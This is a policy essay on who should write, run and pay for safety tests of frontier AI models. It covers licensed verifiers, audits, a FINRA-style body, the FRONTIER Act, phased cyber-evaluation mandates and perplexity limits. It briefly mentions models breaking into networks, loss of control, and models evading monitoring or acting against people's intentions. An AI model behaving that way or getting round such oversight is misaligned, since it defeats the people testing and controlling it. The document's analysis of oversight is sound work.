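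## 2026: proposals for who should write and run the tests

A country like Australia, which will have to rely on other people's tests of frontier models, has a strong interest in who writes and runs those tests. Developers now mostly do both, even under the American state laws and the EU's code. Academics, legislators and the heads of two leading developers have proposed giving at least part of the work to someone else. They disagree about whether it should go to competing private firms, auditors, a single industry-funded body or a federal agency. Others think it is too early to make any test compulsory.

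### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a market in regulation. Hadfield, an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works for Anthropic, first circulated the idea in 2019. They think legislatures and agencies cannot turn legal duties into technical requirements fast enough. But if governments leave the job to industry standards bodies, private companies end up deciding questions that belong to voters, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency. The European committees faced this problem when they had to set thresholds for fundamental rights.

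Under their plan, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators, which can write detailed requirements, monitor its clients and penalise violations. For a bank that uses AI to approve payments, the government might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. One private regulator might require written procedures, while another might build software that samples the bank's transactions automatically. If the software catches more fraud for less money, banks should switch to the firm that built it.

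Companies might instead switch to whichever regulator is most lenient, a risk Europe already runs by letting manufacturers choose their notified body. To address this risk, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government license and audit the private regulators, judging them by whether they achieve the required outcomes.

That works if the government can observe the outcomes. Fraud happens every day, so the figures would soon reveal a bad regulator, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a private regulator supervises five frontier developers for four years without a disaster. By the 3/T rule used for flight software, those 20 company-years support only the claim that each company's annual chance of a disaster is below 15%. A careless regulator could easily have the same clean record as a careful one, and it would probably charge less. For catastrophic risks, the government would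 therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to buy. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making private oversight optional and rewarding companies that accept it. The government would authorise several private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations, to certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect a certified developer from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) over what customers do with its models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

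The reward weakens one of the developer's reasons to be careful, and it may leave victims with nobody to sue who could pay damages. Boiler insurers, by contrast, had a reason to prevent accidents because they paid for the damage. Ball replies that certified companies would have to meet a higher standard than they otherwise would, and his proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing by being lax. It is also hard to predict how many companies would join, since a developer that expects courts to blame the user anyway has little reason to pay for protection.

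### Auditing the whole company

Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost every week. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want outsiders to examine the whole company. A released model can pass every test while its developer uses a stronger version internally with weaker controls, or stores the model where a thief could copy it.

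Brundage and colleagues think publishing more information cannot solve this, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. The auditors they propose would examine the model's internals, records of its training and of how the company allocates computing power, and the minutes and policies behind safety decisions. They would also interview staff. They could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or have an AI system summarise it for them. The auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

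The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| AI Assurance Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and assesses the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
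| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

So even an auditor that met the near-term goal could not rule out that the company had deceived it. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which relied on an API and information from Anthropic, probably belongs near the bottom of this scale.

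An auditor would also list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would expire once the company changed something important. Automated monitoring would check for such changes between the deeper reviews. This system would suit frontier models much better than the annual audit in Illinois.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditing could turn into box-ticking, and that an auditor depends on the client that pays it. Several of them work for organisations that could expect to get some of the auditing work. They propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse,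 to inspect accounting firms. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

An inspector of accountants can compare accounts with detailed accounting rules. An inspector of AI auditors could check whether an auditor read the right documents and interviewed the right people, but would have much less basis for judging whether the auditor's biology test was any good. Letting auditors choose their own measures would improve on checking whether a company has kept its own promises, but it wouldn't supply a reliable measure where none exists, and two competent auditors might choose different measures.

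### An industry-funded standards body

In June 2026 the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and published a plan for a more systematic approach on 14 July.

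Hassabis wants an American standards body that the leading developers pay for. They would give it their models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Most of the body's board members would be independent. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow, and hopes to have it running by the end of the year.

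The plan follows the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and most of them must be members to do business. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, investigates violations, and can fine or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules.

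The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the system to a 1934 law that let stock exchanges govern themselves while the SEC held powers in reserve. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and change the private bodies' rules. Congress later made a similar change after two crashes, tightening the rules for delegating aircraft certification to Boeing's employees.

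Hassabis's plan won support quickly. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would oversee the new body because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. But it would be supervising experts on pathogens and cyberattacks, subjects far outside its usual work. The administration circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*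 reported that it had made no further progress.

### Who pays the examiner

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare a testing body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. (Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the NSA, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.) A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages paid an agency to rate the bundle's safety, and could hire another agency if it disliked the rating. The commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

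The parallel is not exact, because Hassabis proposes a single body. A developer could not take its model to a more lenient rival, as it might under Ball's plan or in a regulatory market. But the body would depend on very few companies for funding. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so none can do much harm by threatening to withhold its fees. If three or four developers paid for most of an AI testing body, each would have far more influence.

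FINRA's own record raises some doubts. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label.

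Hassabis proposes two safeguards, an independent majority on the board and government oversight. FINRA has both, and its public governors must outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues note that concerns about its independence persist because the public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time.

One proposal would divide the work among separate organisations. For a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network, a body with no money from AI companies would specify what the model has to achieve, how many attempts it gets and which result counts as dangerous. Developers would pay an engineering organisation such as MLCommons to build the simulated network and the testing software. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND, would run the evaluation. A developer that disliked the result could not get the pass mark changed by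 threatening to stop paying for the simulated network.

The division would help, but the engineers who build a simulated network also affect how hard it is to break into, so the people who write the specification would need to check their work. Nguyen and colleagues also do not say who would pay for the specification. Their proposal for securing access is a good one. Each developer would commit funding and access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

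Secrecy is another difficulty, and stockbroking offers little guidance on it because FINRA's inspections do not produce national security secrets. A body that tested every developer's unreleased models would soon hold such secrets, and foreign spies would want them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving confidential findings to the developer and classifying only the details of dangerous capabilities. The public would then learn more than it does under Executive Order 14409.

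The Cato Institute objects to the compulsory stage of such a plan on constitutional grounds. Congress generally cannot give a private organisation coercive power unless public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would probably need similar supervision, and the extra reviews and appeals would take away some of the speed that makes self-regulation attractive.

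Cato would prefer several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the field. The cybersecurity agency CISA would supervise one, for example, and the Department of Health and Human Services another. The agency would issue any order blocking a release, or review it before it took effect. This arrangement suits cyber and biological risks better than loss of control, which has no established agency. One general-purpose model might also have to satisfy several bodies.

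Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code, objected to the voluntary start. He understood the practical reasons for it but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing, according to Kahn. Without a roadmap, somebody has to decide when the tests have become "effective and robust", and developers that prefer a voluntary scheme can always find faults in a test.

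### An agency on the aviation model

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government itself to have the power to block unsafe models, through what Axios describes as an agency like the FAA. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

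Evaluators inside the company could examine a model while it was still in development. The waiting period would also be easy to enforce once the law defined "much stronger", because checking a date is easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. But an AI agency would not have the FAA's long experience, and it would have to use tests that soon become obsolete to decide whether to block a model.

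Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks, who had liked Hassabis's plan, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were asking for rules that new competitors could not afford to follow. A defender can point out that the plan would also constrain Anthropic, and that a public agency is easier to hold to account than a body funded by its members. Whether the rules favoured established companies would depend largely on which developers they covered.

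### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, combines several of these ideas. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the bill on 23 July. Its sponsors are Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and two more members of each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by size, measured over the previous three years:

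| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the government |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

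A company must meet both conditions to move up a level. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would therefore stay at the lowest level, even if it had the world's most capable model.

Many of the duties resemble those in the state laws, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks. The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours. The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, far more than under California's law.

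The verifiers would write and run their own assessments. To get a licence, an organisation would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods to the Under Secretary, who would have to find them adequate. A licensed verifier would get access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations. The bill does not itself make rejecting them an offence, although the Under Secretary's rules could require corrections in some circumstances.

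The verifier has to decide whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion but could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of the disaster at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and find the model acceptable, while one who puts it at 10% would calculate a loss of $100 billion and find it unacceptable. Nobody has a method that can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The bill requires verifiers to deal with this problem and the Under Secretary to judge how well they have done so.

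The bill would protect verifiers from some lawsuits, rather than developers as Ball proposes. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some limit on damages, few organisations would risk assessing a product that might cause billions of dollars in losses. But this protection leaves the verifier with little money at stake when it approves a bad model. It would still risk its licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if the models it approved turned out not to be acceptable. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to put warnings in writing, though they might issue too many.

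Developers would not need approval before releasing a model, but the government could stop one through emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. Developers could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

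This would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would give developers a procedure that Anthropic did not have in June, though an administration might still issue an export-control order on other grounds.

A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, complains that under the bill the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. The threshold for damage is $1 billion, as in California's law, so a model likely to cause $200 million in damage would not qualify. The power is broader on timing, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which could mean that the risk must already exist but the disaster could be years away. A court would probably have to decide whether that reading is correct.

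The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Developers would have one set of rules, which state attorneys general could help enforce. But California could not require a stricter audit if the federal verifiers proved lenient, and Newsom's November proposal for mandatory outside oversight would probably be unlawful.

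If the bill passed, very large developers would have at least a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first verifier with room for clients received a licence. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

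### The case for waiting

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing regime for AI. A more technical argument for waiting is that a law passed now would lock in poor measures. Ball gives the example of thresholds based on training compute, many of which missed the first "reasoning" models. Those models were plainly at the frontier, but much of their ability came from a later stage of training. Nguyen and colleagues, who do want a regulator, concede that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Companies may also resist replacing a bad test once they have built their compliance departments around it.

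Opponents of a mandate also worry about competition. A $10 million assessment would take 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion on development, but 10% for one that spends $100 million. Ball points out that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Official approval could also become a selling point. Hassabis expects the frontier designation to be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset".

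The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the second concern. Only very large developers need a verifier, and the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds as costs change, but cannot lower them. Ball estimates that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so a model trained with far less than 10²⁶ operations could eventually be as dangerous as today's largest ones and still fall outside the law.

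Supporters of regulation have a partial answer to the first concern too. Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a company's processes and monitoring rather than a single score, and openly describing early results as provisional. Such a mandate would leave the government less committed to a test that turns out to be bad, but the public would also learn less about whether a particular model is safe.

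Waiting to pass a testing law carries the risk that a dangerous model will appear in the meantime, but it also creates a problem for developers. When the government intervened in June without such a law, they had no published criteria to meet and no clear way to appeal. Those who prefer no mandate have to explain why that would not happen again.

| Plan | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Latest status |
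|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Licensed private regulators, to meet the government's outcomes | The same regulators | Regulated companies | Depends on the powers the government grants | Academic proposal |
| Opt-in certification | Private bodies the government authorises | The same bodies | Developers that opt in | Nobody; a body can only refuse to certify | Academic proposal |
| Frontier AI auditing | Auditors, under standards the government approves | Accredited auditors | Developers, until someone finds a better arrangement | Nobody; auditors report | Proposal; Illinois requires narrower audits from 2028 |
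| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with government laboratories on security matters | Leading developers | Nobody at first, later the body | Draft executive order reportedly stalled |
| Separated functions | A body with no industry money | Public-interest institutions | Developers pay for shared infrastructure | Undecided | Think-tank proposal |
| Amodei's agency | Undecided | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Undecided | A federal agency | Outline for legislation, November 2026 |
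| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, with the Under Secretary's approval | Licensed verifiers | Developers | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Referred to two House committees in July 2026 |
| No mandate yet | Developers and outside testers, by agreement | The same | Varies | The developer | Federal cyber testing remains voluntary |

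## How a phased evaluation mandate could work

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether a model's catastrophic risk was acceptable, although nobody can measure that risk well. A legislature could instead begin with duties that a court can enforce now and add stricter ones as tests improve. Suppose it requires developers to evaluate every frontier model for dangerous cyber capability before release. Cyber is the easiest hazard to start with because testers can check whether a model got into a simulated network. The four stages below are an illustration based on published proposals, and no government has adopted them in this form.

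| Stage | What must happen before release | Gaps it can work with | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common report | The developer files its results and methods in a set format | Capacity, access, method | A test procedure that several developers can run and that separates weak models from strong ones |
| Shared protocol | The developer runs the same tests as its rivals, in the same way | Capacity, access, part of the method gap | Separate teams get matching results from the same model |
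| Independent repeat | An outside party runs the tests again | Part of the capacity and method gaps | Scores predict what models can do against realistic, defended networks |
| Pass mark | The model scores below a limit | None | |

Each step of an AI evaluation mandate has to wait for evidence because the test is unfinished. The air bag phase-in of the 1980s could follow fixed dates because the crash-test dummy and the safety devices already existed.

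### A common report

The report would state which version of the model the developer tested, whether its safeguards were on, and what tools, time and computing power the model had. It would also give the number of tasks, attempts and successes, and explain how the developer checked for cheating.

Companies could start filing such reports quickly. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and found its disclosure rules the most ready to use. Developers already publish safety frameworks and model reports, and California's SB 53 and the EU's code contain formats that Congress could copy. But OpenAI's proposal did not specify what a report must contain, how often companies must file one, or who decides whether a company has redacted too much. Khan suggests giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy.

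A regulator with no laboratory can still check whether a report is complete, and a court can punish a company that releases a system without a complete report. False figures are harder to catch, though the regulator could demand the test records. Even this modest reporting duty would go further than the accord that the White House and six AI companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight but is voluntary.

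If no usable procedure emerges from the reports, the reporting duty continues. But developers produce the evidence, and one that doesn't want a shared protocol could keep its results hard to compare. A review date, perhaps after two years, would help by requiring the regulator to either adopt one of the procedures companies had filed or publish its reasons for rejecting them all.

### A shared protocol

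A protocol specifies the kind of task, the number of attempts, the tools, the budget and the scoring. The regulator can penalise a developer for departing from it, even if nobody yet knows how well the score reflects the danger. In the terms used for public-sector AI, the protocol must be reliable at this stage but does not yet have to be valid.

A fixed set of test tasks will also become less useful over time. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and companies have since stopped reporting scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. The law should therefore set the procedure for replacing tasks and let a testing body choose them. In *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*,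 Frazier (2023) proposed a body modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which revised its frontal crash tests as carmakers learned to do well on the old ones.

The regulator could check whether the protocol is reliable by having several teams run it on the same open-weight model. If two teams each run 200 tasks and report success rates of 4% and 6%, chance could easily explain the difference. If they report 4% and 15%, the protocol leaves too many choices to the tester.

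Without that agreement, repeating an evaluation independently would be of little use, since a developer could blame any discrepancy on the other team's set-up. The regulator would do better to keep the protocol as a minimum requirement and send inspectors to watch developers run it.

### An independent repeat

An outside tester needs a legal right to test the version the developer plans to release, both with and without its safeguards. The government needs staff who can judge the tester's work, even if it doesn't have enough to run every test itself. Khan points out that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

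Testers need both access to a company's information and the ability to pass on what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually wide access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which it said was to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but readers cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of the company's own risk teams. A mandate would have to make such access compulsory and let the evaluators give the government an unredacted report.

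The mandate also needs a rule for late evaluations. OpenAI's proposal would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would then bind only as far as the agency had the staff to keep up. But if developers had to wait however long the evaluation took, an understaffed agency could hold up the whole industry. A reasonable compromise is a time limit that starts only when the tester has everything it asked for, so that a developer gains nothing by handing over the model late.

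At this stage the regulator can enforce access, and it can investigate a developer whose reported score differs from the repeat test's by more than chance would explain. Before setting a pass mark, it needs to know whether scores predict how well models can attack real networks. It could compare the scores with the models' success at attacking realistic networks that have working defences, and later with incident reports. If models with low scores still break into defended networks, the protocol is measuring the wrong thing.

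That evidence may never come, in which case the mandate would remain a system of verified disclosure. The government would then need something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders to deal with a particular dangerous model. Hassabis's plan would also need a trigger of this kind before its voluntary phase could become compulsory.

### A pass mark

A limit on what a model can do without safeguards would come too late, because GPT-6.2 Astra has already broken into AISI's hardest network in every run. A more practical limit would apply to the version the public receives, and testers would try to get past its safeguards. A model that failed could still go to vetted users while the developer strengthened the safeguards.

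Suppose the limit is success on 10% of tasks. A score below 10% is not enough, because a dangerous model can have a lucky day, from the developer's point of view. The regulator could require that the upper 95% confidence bound fall below the limit. For x successes in n tasks, the exact one-sided bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to x

This is the true success rate at which a result as low as x would turn up only 5% of the time. (With no successes, it reduces to roughly 3/n, the rule from flight software.)

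| Result | Observed rate | Upper bound | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 50 tasks | 4% | 12.1% | No |
| 8 successes in 200 tasks | 4% | 7.1% | Yes |

Both models succeed on 4% of their tasks, but only the 200-task test rules out a rate above 10% with the required confidence. To pass, a model may succeed on at most one of 50 tasks, or 12 of 200. A model with a true success rate of 4% has about a 40% chance of passing the 50-task test and a 94% chance of passing the 200-task test, so a developer with a safe model has good reason to pay for more tasks.

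A developer whose dangerous model fails the test has a reason to keep submitting new versions. A model exactly at the 10% limit passes the short test about 3.4% of the time. If the developer submits 20 slightly different versions and the results are independent, there is an even chance that at least one passes. The law would have to make developers register every attempt in advance, so that failed attempts are also on record.

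The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 200 tasks are really 50 puzzles in four versions each, and a model that solves one version always solves the other three. Eight successes then amount to two solved puzzles out of 50, and the bound is back at 12%. For partial overlap, a common approximation is

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ the correlation between their results. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 tasks are worth 80, and the bound rises to about 9.8%, which is barely a pass.

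Weak elicitation is a worse problem than sampling error, because no formula corrects for it. The bound accounts only for sampling error in the testers' set-up, and an attacker may have a better set-up. If better tools doubled the success rate, a bound of 7% would become 14%. The regulator could have a second team try to raise the score, and let the pass expire when better tools appear. It would still have to judge how much margin to leave.

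### Would perplexity be a better measure?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring something much more general. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each token that actually came next, then over N tokens

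perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before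 each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Loss is attractive as a measure because a regulator using it would not have to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Loss per token is awkward to compare across companies, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70, the one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.70 per token and the one that splits it into 140 scores 0.50. This seems fixable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that a third party could fairly easily build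 a shared dataset for all developers, and scoring per character would remove the effect of different token counts.

Anthropic's chief science officer raised more serious difficulties on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). One is that loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

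Kaplan's other two objections concern incentives. A developer could, with little effort, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

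Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some of the text, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as one part of a scheme, provided a competent third party judges compliance. They note that Pachocki names no such party.

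Perplexity could help decide which models need the cyber test, but it cannot serve as the pass mark because no perplexity value shows whether a model can break into a network. The current thresholds in American law count training operations, and they are becoming outdated. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, so it may still cover some of these models, but a law that missed the leading models would be close to useless.

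A threshold based on perplexity alone would also have missed gains made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training. A law could instead cover any model that crosses a threshold for any one of computing power, perplexity, or general capability after training. Kaplan likewise wants to track loss, overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

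### Does approval regulation fit frontier AI?

By the last stage, the mandate would be a form of approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Medicines are the standard example, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list the conditions that make approval work for them. The regulator can identify the molecule and the company behind it. It knows which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and has statistical methods for estimating them. Trials are hard to hide, and so are sales of an unapproved drug, because doctors and insurers would notice them.

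Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A model changes with each update and each new tool, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved. Several companies may contribute to the finished system. For some harms, nobody can estimate a meaningful probability, let alone measure one in a trial.

Regulation itself helped create some of these conditions for medicines. A molecule under study is easy to identify partly because the law requires companies to register it, and the FDA's standards of review developed alongside pharmacology and experimental methods. Reports and a shared protocol could create similar conditions for AI by making developers register each version and settling what counts as a test. Carpenter and Ezell themselves think better evaluations and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the difficulties.

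In their account, drug companies follow the testing rules because they need the results to get approval, and they behave well because they will need approval for other drugs later. The harder problem for a phased mandate is that the regulator cannot refuse approval until the last stage, so it lacks this leverage while it is trying to improve the tests. It can recover some of it by barring release until the report is complete and, later, until the repeat test is done, because developers would then need its cooperation well before it could block a release over a bad score.

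On balance, the objection is a convincing reason not to start with a pass mark. For loss-of-control risks, it may hold for a long time, but it is weaker for cyber risks, where the regulator can at least observe whether a model succeeds. However, a secretly trained model is easier to put to use than an unapproved drug.

### Empty terms and late rules

Khan objects to leaving the measures until later for a different reason. OpenAI's proposal attached several duties to "severe risk" without defining it, and left a federal agency to develop the missing measurements with the companies. A duty to track something nobody can measure cannot be enforced. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. Khan also warns that if Congress overrides the state laws first, the country could lose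 working rules before the federal ones function.

The reply is that no duty should depend on a term that a later rule has to define. A developer can report the tests it ran before anyone defines "severe". The pass mark would have no legal effect until the regulator had published the limit, the protocol and the evidence for both. State laws would stay in force until a working federal duty replaced them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on some models, but is a reason to pass process rules now, because they produce the missing evidence. This reply does not help someone who wants protection from a dangerous model this year, because reporting a danger does not remove it.

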